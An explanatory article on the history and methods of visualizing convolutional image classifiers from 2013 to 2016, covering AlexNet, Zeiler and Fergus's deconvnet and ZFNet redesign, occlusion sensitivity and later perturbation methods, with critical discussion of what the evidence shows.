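# Deconvolutional networks and gradient-based visualization of convolutional networks, 2013 to 2016

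## Convolutional networks in 2012 and the problem of seeing inside them

A convolutional neural network, or convnet, is a program that classifies images by applying the same small learned filters at every position of the picture, layer after layer. In 2012 a convnet won by a wide margin in the best-known image recognition contest, but nobody could say in detail what its layers had learned to detect. Between 2013 and 2016 researchers responded by developing methods that turn the activity inside a convnet into pictures. One of the earliest, the deconvolutional network, traces a signal from deep in the classifier back to the pixels. Many others use gradients, which measure how fast one number in the network changes with another. The pictures shaped how people think about these systems, though later tests showed that some of the sharpest ones depend little on what the network decided.

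Convnets are much older than 2012. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace them to the Neocognitron, a model that Kunihiko Fukushima based loosely on the visual cortex, and then to LeNet, Yann LeCun's 1998 network for reading handwriting. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, has the same basic parts at a much larger scale. Researchers used AlexNet or a close relative in many of the early visualization papers, so it makes a good example.

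### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A filter in the first layer is a block of weights 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colours deep. The network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the bright and dark parts of the patch line up with the positive and negative weights. The network then moves the block 4 pixels (the stride) and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image, a process called convolution. The sums from one filter form a 55 by 55 grid of responses, called the filter's feature map. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 feature maps.

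Using the same filter at every position reduces the number of weights. All 96 filters together need fewer than 35,000, but the layer would need about 44 billion if each of its 290,400 outputs had its own weight for every number in the image. Sharing filters this way also makes sense for images, since an edge looks much the same in the top left corner as in the bottom right.

Each response then goes through the rectified linear function, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. ReLU was chosen mostly because it made training faster. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced AlexNet, compared two versions of a four-layer network on a set of small images.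 The version with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the one with the older tanh function.

Max pooling follows some layers and shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. AlexNet uses 3 by 3 regions and moves 2 steps at a time, so a 55 by 55 map becomes 27 by 27. If an edge in the image shifts by a pixel or so, the pooled map often barely changes, which helps recognition. But the pooled map no longer records where in each region the largest value was, so any method for going back from a deep layer to the pixels has to deal with that loss.

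The second convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum, but over the first layer's pooled feature maps instead of three colours. Three more convolutional layers follow, and by the end the network has reduced the image to 256 maps of 6 by 6 values each.

How much of the image can affect one of those values? The region of the input that can do so is the value's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

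r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling region in layer l, and the s's are the strides of the layers below it. Every layer widens the field, and it does so more when the strides below it are large. For AlexNet the formula gives 11 pixels at the first convolutional layer, 51 at the second, 99, 131 and 163 at the next three, and 195 after the last pooling step. Values therefore depend on a small patch of the image in the first layer and on most of the image by the top of the convolutional stack.

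These widths are upper limits. A pixel near the centre of the field has many more paths to the output than one at the edge, so it usually affects the output more. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Luo, Li and colleagues found that this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

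The last three layers are fully connected, which means that every neuron takes input from every value in the layer below. Two of them have 4,096 neurons each. The final one has 1,000, one for each category in the contest, and its raw outputs are the class scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all the classes. The difference between score and probability matters for visualization. Suppose there are only two classes, and "dog" scores 5 while "cat" scores 3. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. If the score for "cat" drops to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, although its own score has not moved. A picture that explains the probability of "dog" may therefore be partly about the absence of cats. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman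 (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the scores when they synthesized images to represent a class.

### Backpropagation, continued to the pixels

AlexNet has about 60 million weights and biases, and no person chose their final values. Training started from random weights and used 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. For each photograph, the network produces a probability for each possible label, and a number called the loss measures how little probability went to the right one. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds these directions by computing how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, for all the weights in one pass from the output back to the input.

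One pixel and one neuron are enough to show how backpropagation works. Suppose a pixel with value x = 2 feeds a ReLU neuron through the weight w = 3, so the neuron's activation is h = 6. The neuron feeds a class score through the weight v = 0.5, so the score is S = 3. A small increase in h raises S by 0.5 times that amount, so the backward signal at the neuron is 0.5. Multiplying this signal by x gives 1, the rate at which the score changes with w. Multiplying it by w gives 1.5, the rate at which the score changes with the pixel. If the neuron's sum were negative, the ReLU would output zero, small changes to x or w would not affect the score, and both rates would be zero.

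A real network has many paths from each weight to the output, and backpropagation adds up their contributions. At a max pooling step, it sends the signal only to the position that held the largest value, because the other positions had no effect on the output. In training, each weight then moves by a small multiple of its rate of change, and the process repeats with the next batch of images. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through their training set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

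Training needs only the rates for the weights, because the pixels are data and don't need adjusting. But the calculation can continue to the pixels with almost no extra computation, as in the toy case, where the signal was multiplied by w. Simonyan and colleagues held the trained weights fixed, started from a class score instead of the loss, and carried the backward pass all the way to the image. For an image of AlexNet's size, one pass yields 150,528 numbers, each the rate at which the score would change with one colour value of one pixel. These numbers already form a kind of picture, and several later methods differ from this one mainly in how they change the signal during the backward pass.

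### The contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs from the web. From 2010, its organizers ran a yearly contest on a part of it with 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In the official results for 2012, AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had an error of 16.4% with only the supplied training data. The best entry that was not a convnet had an error of 26.2%. The 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five similar networks. A single one had an error of 18.2%, and a version with extra training data reached 15.3%.

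*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the jump was worth three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether one tracks the raw error, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The exact number deserves little weight because the earlier trend rests on just two contests. ImageNet's own analysis found SuperVision ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories, so the win did not depend on a few of them.

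The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used the standard approach of the time. People designed the measurements, such as summaries of the edge directions in each small patch, and only the classifier on top learned from data. An engineer could say what every number in such a system measured. AlexNet learned the measurements too, which made many people in the field uneasy. In a prologue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

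The complaint still had some merit after AlexNet won. Krizhevsky and colleagues knew which components mattered because they had removed them one at a time. Removing any of the middle layers, for example, lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points. That shows a layer is useful, but not what it does. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote of the new convnets that "there is no clear understanding of why they perform so well". Their concern was practical as well as scientific, because without such an understanding, building a better network is trial and error.

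### What one could look at, and what one could not

Only the first layer's filters could be viewed directly as images, because each is a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights, the same shape as a tiny colour photograph. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 and found stripes and edges at various angles and widths, along with blobs of colour. They had split the network across two graphics cards with limited connections between them, and in every training run the filters on one card were mostly colour-agnostic while those on the other were mostly colour-specific.

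The trick stops working at the second layer. A filter there has 5 by 5 by 48 weights, and the 48 are feature maps from the layer below instead of colours. The filter could be printed as 48 small grey squares, but each square would only show the weights on another filter's responses after a ReLU and a pooling step have altered them, and it is hard to work out what image all 48 add up to. By the third layer the filters are 256 maps deep. The ReLUs and the pooling also mean that a deep unit (one feature map, or one neuron of a fully connected layer) has no single pattern of pixels to print, because which pixels matter, and in which direction, changes from one image to the next.

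People's ideas about the deeper layers were mostly expectations. According to the prologue, neuroscientists and psychologists had long supposed that a hierarchy of feature detectors would be a good way to recognize objects. The edges in AlexNet's first layer fitted the bottom of such a hierarchy well. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning now teaches, in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, that deeper layers compose these edges into textures, parts and object categories, but nobody in 2012 could have learned this by looking at AlexNet's weights.

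Krizhevsky and colleagues made one attempt to examine the network's upper layers. They took the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for a test image and looked for the training images with the most similar activations. Photographs of elephants retrieved other elephants in quite different poses. The layer therefore responds similarly to different pictures of elephants, but the test doesn't show which parts of the picture are responsible.

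A few tools already existed. Activation maximization, which adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds strongly, dates from 2009, though its inventors had used it on networks that were not convolutional. Deconvolutional networks date from 2011 and were originally meant to learn features without labels.

### Three questions

The methods of 2013 to 2016 are easier to understand if we separate three questions about a trained convnet. The first is what in an image caused a particular activation. If a unit in the fourth layer responds strongly to a photograph of a bus, the cause might be the wheels, the windows or the lettering on the side. The second is where in the image the evidence for a class lies. If the network classifies the photograph as "bus", the evidence could be the vehicle or the road beneath it. The third is what image a given unit, class or layer would respond to, which requires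 making a new image.

| Question | Method | First published | How it makes the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in this image drove this activation? | Deconvnet | 2013 | Projects one activation back to the pixels by running the layers in reverse |
| What in this image drove this activation? | Guided backpropagation | 2014 | Carries backpropagation to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way |
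| Where in this image is the evidence for this class? | Occlusion sensitivity | 2013 | Covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output |
| Where in this image is the evidence for this class? | Saliency map | 2013 | Shows how strongly the class score changes with each pixel |
| Where in this image is the evidence for this class? | Class activation mapping; Grad-CAM | 2015; 2016 | Weights the last convolutional feature maps by their importance for the class |
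| What image would this unit, class or layer respond to? | Activation maximization on ImageNet convnets | 2013 | Adjusts an image step by step until a unit or class score is large |
| What image would this unit, class or layer respond to? | Representation inversion | 2014 | Reconstructs an image from the activations of a whole layer |

The categories in the table overlap. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a gradient can start from any neuron in the network, so the technique behind saliency maps can also explain a unit in a middle layer, and people have used guided backpropagation to explain class scores. Representation inversion doesn't quite fit its row, because it starts from the activations that a particular photograph produced. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) give it a separate category in their survey, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, because it interprets a whole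 layer, while activation maximization and the deconvnet interpret single neurons.

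## The deconvolutional network and the redesign of AlexNet

The deconvnet began as a method for learning features from images without labels. Matthew Zeiler, then a doctoral student of Rob Fergus at New York University, worked on it for about three years before using it to look inside a classifier. In the first paper, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a network that works in the opposite direction to a convnet. It starts from feature maps and builds an image, by placing a copy of a filter wherever that filter's map has a nonzero value and adding up all the copies. For one colour channel of an image y, with feature maps z and filters f, training minimizes

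C(y) = (λ/2) ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|

where ∗ stands for convolution. The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the real one. The second is a penalty on the values in the maps, which pushes the model to explain each image with only a few copies of its filters, and λ sets the balance between the two. All images share the same filters, but each image has its own feature maps, and the model has to search for them. Since the image is a convolution of the maps with the filters, recovering the maps is a deconvolution, which gave the network its name.

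Zeiler and colleagues trained one three-layer model on photographs of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. The first layers learned edges, the second layers corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third layers boxes and groups of parallel lines. These deeper features were easy to view because the model turned features into pixels, a property the later visualization method depends on.

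The 2010 model had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling between the layers, so they needed a way to undo it when they rebuilt the image. They used switches, which record where the largest value in each pooling region was. To undo the pooling, the model puts each value back in its recorded position and fills the rest of the region with zeros.

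They also tested what happens without the switches. When they spread each value evenly over its region, the reconstructions blurred. When they put each value in the centre of its region, parts of the image jittered out of place. Classifiers that used the reconstructed features were less accurate in both cases.

### From learning features to probing a classifier

At this stage the group had little faith in ordinary convnets. In their December 2010 technical report, *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that convnets did well on handwritten digits but less well on harder images. They attributed this to the training signal fading as it passes down through many layers, and to the inconvenient amount of labelled data that supervised training needs.

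AlexNet weakened both objections, and deconvolutional networks had their own problems. In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) recalls an attempt to make them better classifiers by adding a term for the class labels to the training objective. The terms were too hard to balance, and the model became unstable. Searching for each image's feature maps was also too slow for millions of images, and storing the pooling positions took too much memory. Zeiler found it simple to switch to convnets because the forward pass of one kind of network is the backward pass of the other.

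The group first applied a deconvnet to a trained convnet in January 2013, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). The paper was mainly about stopping convnets from memorizing their training images. Its method picks a value at random from each pooling region, with probability proportional to the value's size, instead of always keeping the largest. If a region holds 1.6, 2.4 and zeros, the method keeps the 1.6 with probability 0.4 and the 2.4 with probability 0.6.

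To see what the random choices did, they projected the third-layer feature maps for a photograph of a horse back to the pixels. With max pooling, the result kept many of the photograph's edges. With average pooling, which doesn't pick out a largest value, the result had no discernible structure. They then chose the pooling positions in the stochastic network uniformly at random, ignoring the sizes of the values, and almost all of the structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers.

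On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's networks with max and average pooling had almost the same test error, 19.4% and 19.2%, which suggests that the network with average pooling had not learned less. The edges of the horse therefore seem to depend heavily on the stored positions, regardless of what the network had learned about horses. Zeiler and Fergus took the result as a sign that the positions hold structural information about the image, and did not discuss what it meant for using the deconvnet to examine networks.

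### One activation, step by step

By the summer of 2013, visualization had become a subject in its own right. In a July talk, *Training Large Convolutional Neural Network Models for Image Classification*, Fergus (2013) presented it as a way to understand networks like AlexNet. The paper followed in November. Its deconvnet uses the filters of a trained convnet in reverse and is not itself trained.

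The procedure starts with a normal forward pass. The convnet processes a photograph, and the program stores every feature map along with the switches from every max pooling step. The user then picks one activation, such as the strongest value in one feature map of the fifth layer, and the program sets all the other activations in that layer to zero. From there it repeats three operations for each layer on the way down:

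1. **Unpool.** Put each value back in the position that the switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else. Layers without pooling skip this step.
2. **Rectify.** Apply the ReLU to the signal, so that negative values become zero.
3. **Filter.** Apply the transposed versions of the layer's own filters, which carries the signal to the layer below.

A small example shows the first two operations. Suppose a feature map is 4 by 4 and the network pools it in separate 2 by 2 regions. (AlexNet's regions are 3 by 3 and overlap, but the principle is the same.) On the way up, the largest values in the four regions are 5, 2, 4 and 6, and the switches record their positions. On the way down, suppose the layers above send back 3, −1, 0.5 and 2 for the same regions.

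| Row | Feature map on the way up | Signal after unpooling | Signal after rectifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

The 3 goes in the first position of the second row because the 5 was there in the forward pass. Without the switches, each of the four values could go in any of the four positions in its region, giving 256 possible arrangements.

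A filter with three weights, 1, 2 and −1, illustrates the filtering step. On the way up, the network multiplies three neighbouring values in the layer below by these weights and adds the products. On the way down, a signal of 3 adds 3, 6 and −3 to the same three positions. Each value adds a scaled copy of the filter to the layer below, and the copies are summed where they overlap. The 2010 network built an image from its feature maps in the same way. In code, the downward step is a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

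The downward calculation does not use the forward values 5, 2, 4 and 6. Once the user has picked an activation, its size only makes the whole picture stronger or weaker. The photograph otherwise affects the picture only through the switches, which are the positions of the largest values in each pooling step. AlexNet pools after its first, second and fifth convolutional layers, so for an activation in the fifth layer, before the last pooling step, everything specific to the photograph comes from the switches of the first two pooling steps.

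AlexNet also rescales its responses according to the activity of neighbouring feature maps, but Zeiler and Fergus chose to leave this operation out of the deconvnet. For the rectifying step, they also tried blocking the signal wherever the ReLU had output zero on the way up, as backpropagation does, but the pictures were much less clear. They kept the version that gave clearer pictures, although clarity alone doesn't show that a picture is more faithful to the network.

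They acknowledged that the deconvnet is limited to showing one activation at a time, while a layer represents an image by the joint activity of all its units.

### Nine activations beside nine patches

Each projection is based on one photograph. If a unit responds to a dog's face, the projection will show that dog's face, but the viewer can't tell whether the unit depends on the eyes, the fur or the round outline. Zeiler and Fergus argued that activation maximization has a similar weakness, because it finds one ideal input but doesn't show how far the input can vary before the response drops.

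They therefore searched the 50,000 validation images for the nine strongest activations of each feature map and projected each one separately. The 2011 paper had done something similar with the 25 strongest activations of selected features. The nine projections are shown in a small grid beside a second grid of the patches of the original photographs that produced them. A feature map probably responds to what its nine projections have in common and is insensitive to the ways they differ.

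The second grid is included because the patches vary more than the projections, and comparing the two can correct a first impression. The best example is a feature map in the fifth layer whose nine patches seem to have little in common because their foreground objects differ. The projections leave out the objects and show the grass behind them. Someone who saw only the patches might have concluded that the unit was responding to nothing in particular, or might have looked for a property the objects shared.

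Zeiler and Fergus chose the displayed feature maps at random rather than picking ones that were easy to interpret. But for each map they showed only nine of the very highest activations. A feature map in the fifth layer has 13 by 13 positions, which gives about 8.5 million values over the validation set. A map whose strongest responses are all to grass could still respond moderately to many other things, and those responses also affect the network's decision.

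### The faults in AlexNet's first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to look for flaws in AlexNet. They trained their own copy and examined its first two layers. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between. Some were what they called "dead" features, which had apparently learned nothing distinctive. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too coarsely.

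They blamed the aliasing on the stride. AlexNet's first layer computes a response only every 4 pixels, so it can't properly represent stripes that repeat more often than every 8 pixels. For instance, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce the same sequence of samples as stripes that repeat every 20. The second layer receives only the samples, so it responds identically to both.

To fix this, they shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and reduced the stride from 4 to 2. Each first-layer feature map grew from 55 by 55 values to 110 by 110, four times as many. They also raised the stride of the second layer from 1 to 2, which kept the later feature maps close to their old size. In the new network, the first-layer filters were more distinctive, fewer were dead, and the aliasing in the second-layer pictures was gone.

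People usually call this network ZFNet, after the initials of Zeiler and Fergus. Training took about 12 days on one graphics card. The wider version has 512, 1,024 and 512 feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5, instead of 384, 384 and 256. The errors below are top-5 errors on the 2012 ImageNet data.

| Network | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% | not given |
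| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 18.1% | not given |
| ZFNet, one network | 16.5% | not given |
| ZFNet with wider layers 3 to 5, one network | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| AlexNet, five networks averaged | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ZFNet, five networks averaged | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Five ZFNets and the wider version averaged | 14.7% | 14.8% |

The best test error is 14.8%, 1.6 points below AlexNet's 16.4%, but it comes from six networks, one of them wider, while AlexNet used five. With five networks each, the difference is 1.1 points.

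### Removing layers

Zeiler and Fergus also extended the experiment in which Krizhevsky and colleagues had removed one layer at a time. They removed up to four layers of AlexNet and trained each reduced network from scratch. Removing layer 7, the second of the two large fully connected layers, raised the top-5 validation error only from 18.1% to 18.4%. Removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%, and removing the convolutional layers 3 and 4 raised it to 22.1%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%.

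"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" calls the effect of removing layers 6 and 7 slight, which understates an increase in error of more than 4 percentage points. The increase is still surprisingly small, given that these two layers hold about 54 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights. Most of the network's weights therefore contribute fairly little to its accuracy.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded from the jump in error to 50.1% that overall depth matters more than any individual part. The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't separate depth from size. The four-layer network also has far fewer weights than the original, and it could not fit its training data. Its first guess was wrong on 71.1% of the training images, compared with 35.1% for the full copy of AlexNet. A fairer test of depth would have compared the full network with a shallow one of the same size.

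Changes in width had smaller effects. Doubling the size of layers 6 and 7 in ZFNet raised the top-5 error from 16.5% to 17.0%, while widening layers 3 to 5 lowered it to 16.0%. Doing both gave 16.9%, with a top-1 error of 10% on the training images but 38.3% on the validation images, so the network had overfit.

These experiments show how well a network can learn without a given layer, but not what that layer did in the original network, because the remaining layers could compensate during training.

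### Did the pictures produce the gain?

The redesign is a well-known example of visualization leading to a better network, and Zeiler and Fergus presented it as one. Their account is plausible because they saw a specific defect and traced it to one setting, and after they changed that setting, both the pictures and the error improved. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, since their copy of AlexNet came within 0.1 points of the original.

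It is harder to establish whether the visualizations were responsible for the improvement. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the strides together and reported no network with only one of the changes, so their results don't show which one helped. They also connected layers 3 to 5 fully, where AlexNet had split the connections between two graphics cards, and this may account for part of the difference. A first layer that samples the image more finely also passes on more detail, which could lower the error even if aliasing had never been a problem.

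The gap in the middle frequencies was visible without a deconvnet, because first-layer filters can be printed directly, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had done in 2012. Only the aliasing in the second layer required the new method. Zeiler and Fergus also saw from printed filters during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the others, so they capped the filters' magnitude, a step they describe as crucial.

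Zeiler and Fergus did not compare their redesign with one by people who had the same time and computers but no visualizations, which would settle the matter. An earlier version of their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), allows a similar comparison. In it, they kept AlexNet's 11 by 11 filters and stride of 4 and instead widened layers 3 to 5, a change they presented as the result of trying different layer sizes and comparing the errors. The widened network had a top-5 validation error of 16.4%, marginally better than the 16.5% of the later redesign. Zeiler's thesis, from January 2014, still has the widened network.

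This suggests that ordinary trial and error could find a gain just as large in a different part of the network, though it is not a clean control, because Zeiler and Fergus already had the deconvnet when they chose the wider layers. The two gains also overlapped heavily. Each change alone lowered the error by about 1.6 or 1.7 points, and both together lowered it by only 2.1.

Other teams also improved on AlexNet in 2013, and their method descriptions do not mention visualizing features. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), the contest's official record, Andrew Howard reached a test error of 13.6%, mainly by training and testing on more varied versions of each image. A team at Adobe reached 15.2% with six networks that had more filters and connections than AlexNet, and with a better choice of image crops.

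The redesign also had a smaller advantage on other data. Zeiler and Fergus froze ZFNet's first seven layers, trained a new final layer on Caltech-101, a collection of images in 101 object categories, and obtained 86.5% accuracy. A group at Berkeley had obtained 86.1% with features from a reimplementation of AlexNet. The difference is within the margin of error, although the two groups may not have trained their final classifiers in the same way.

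The visualizations probably gave Zeiler and Fergus the idea for the new first layer, and that layer probably helped. Their results don't show whether visualization is a faster way to find improvements than trial and error.

### ZFNet and Clarifai

Zeiler had two entries in the 2013 contest, one with Fergus at New York University under the team name ZF, and one alone for the new company Clarifai. The Clarifai entry won, though people often name ZFNet as the winner.

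| Entry in 2013 | Top-5 test error |
|---|---|
| Clarifai, several networks and one trained on 5,000 categories | 11.2% |
| Clarifai, several networks, contest data only | 11.7% |
| Clarifai, one network, contest data only | 12.5% |
| National University of Singapore, best entry | 13.0% |
| ZF, five networks, contest data only | 13.5% |

Clarifai's single network beat every other team's best entry, and the ZF team came third. The ZF team's entry combined four different architectures, so its result differs from the 14.8% in the paper. In the published version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus list Clarifai's 11.7% separately and write that their own model was some way short of it.

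Zeiler credited the deconvnet pictures in the descriptions of both entries. For Clarifai, he wrote that the pictures made it clearer why the model performed well and that this guided the choice of architecture. He gave the number of parameters (65 million) and the training time (ten days on one graphics card), but not the filter sizes, strides or layer widths. Without these, an outsider can't check how much of Clarifai's 4-point lead over a single ZFNet came from changes that the pictures suggested.

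The confusion between the two systems is understandable. Zeiler gave the first talk after the introduction at the organizers' workshop on the results on 7 December 2013, and the schedule lists it as "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks" (ImageNet, 2013). The earlier version of his paper with Fergus had the same title, and the published version, which describes ZFNet, dropped only the word "Neural".

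## Occlusion experiments: covering parts of an image

A convnet that labels a photograph "cow" may be responding to the animal or to the grass around it. The deconvnet can't show which, because it traces one activation inside the network rather than the final classification. Zeiler and Fergus therefore included a simpler experiment in the same paper. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, reran the network, and repeated this with the square in many positions. If the network relies on the object, the probability of the correct class should fall when the square covers the object and change little when it covers the background. The size of the change is the network's occlusion sensitivity.

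For an image x, a class c and a square at position (u, v), the sensitivity is

D(u, v) = P(c | x) − P(c | x with the square at (u, v))

A large positive value means that the covered region supported the class, and a negative value means that the region counted against it. Zeiler and Fergus plotted only the second term as a heat map, which contains the same information. For each position, they also recorded the most probable label and the total activity of the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

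The method needs no gradients, but it needs one forward pass for each position of the square. An image W pixels wide, covered by a square p pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time, takes ((W − p)/s + 1)² passes. A 64-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image takes 441 passes, and halving the step almost quadruples the number.

### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published the results for three photographs. One shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label is "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible.

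The second photograph shows a car. The strongest feature map in layer 5 responds to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct class falls most when the square covers the wheel. The third photograph contains several objects. The strongest feature map responds to faces, while the classification depends on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, not only the strongest.

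Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". Three photographs are little evidence for such a general statement, and the drop in probability only shows that the classification depended on the object. It may also have depended on some of the background. In their closing discussion, they wrote more carefully that the network "is not just using broad scene context".

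### A check on the deconvnet pictures

Zeiler and Fergus also used the experiment to test the deconvnet. When the square covered the region that appears in a feature map's deconvnet picture, the activity of that feature map dropped sharply. They concluded that the picture shows the structure that stimulates the feature map, and that this result validates their other deconvnet pictures.

The drop is good evidence about location, because it shows that something in the covered region affects the unit. It is much weaker evidence about the edges and textures in the picture. The square hides everything beneath it, so the same drop would occur whether the unit responded to a dog's eyes, its fur or the outline of its head. A plain crop of the photograph from the same place would pass this test equally well, even though it contains no information about the network's weights. The photograph of the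 horse in the stochastic pooling paper had already suggested that much of the visible detail comes from the switches. Testing the detail requires changing the weights and checking whether the picture changes, which other researchers did later.

### Eyes and noses in five dogs

Some older recognition systems had an explicit mechanism for matching parts, such as the eyes and nose, between images. A convnet has none, and Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to check whether it had learned something similar. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph i, they subtracted the layer's activations with the part covered from those for the full image:

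εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

Zeiler and Fergus kept only the sign of each change in activation and counted how many signs differed between each pair of dog photographs. A low total means that covering the same part, such as the left eye, changed the activations in much the same way for every dog.

| Covered part | Score in layer 5 | Score in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
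| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose have lower scores than random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus took as a sign that the network matches parts to some degree. In layer 7, the difference almost disappears, perhaps because the upper layers are distinguishing between breeds.

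Five photographs give only ten pairs, and the ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap. The difference could also come from where the covered parts were in the image. Layer 5 has separate entries for each position, so if the dogs' eyes were in similar places and the random patches were more scattered, covering the eyes would change more of the same entries across photographs, even if no unit responded to eyes in particular. This would also explain why the difference nearly vanishes in layer 7, which doesn't have separate entries for each position. Covering the same position in all five photographs, whatever was there, would help to separate the two explanations.

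### Three problems with the square

The most serious problem is that the network may be reacting to the grey square itself, which training photographs rarely contain, and not to the loss of what the square covers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used convnet, labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. A single 64-pixel square covers only about 8% of a 224-pixel image, so the distortion in a normal occlusion map is probably milder.

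Masking parts of an image can itself distort a network's prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that correctly found a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

The square also has no single correct size, because objects and their parts vary in size. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognize it, while a large one covers several things at once, so their effects can't be separated.

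Finally, the method misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network gives "car" a score of 1 if it detects at least one of two wheels, and 0 otherwise. Covering either wheel alone leaves the score at 1, so the map marks neither as important, even though the score depends only on the wheels.

### Later versions

Researchers developed several methods to deal with these problems. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) presented in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaces the grey square with plausible content. It draws ten possible fillings for each window from a statistical model of how pixels depend on their neighbours, and averages the class probability over them. It then compares the odds, p/(1 − p), before and after:

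WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the window)

If covering a window of the image lowers the probability of a class from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the window contributed about 2.6 bits of evidence for the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face was evidence for "cockatoo", while parts of the body were evidence against it and probably for the runner-up, "white wolf".

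Zintgraf and colleagues also varied the window size. Removing even one pixel measurably changed AlexNet's output, but the resulting maps were hard to interpret. Very large windows produced blurry maps, and they settled on 10 pixels. The method is slow, taking about 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG, a deeper convnet. It still removes one window at a time, so it would miss the two wheels.

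Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimizer choose the region. Their mask m has a value for each pixel, from 1 (untouched) to 0 (fully blurred), and gradient descent minimizes

λ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + P(c | x blurred according to m)

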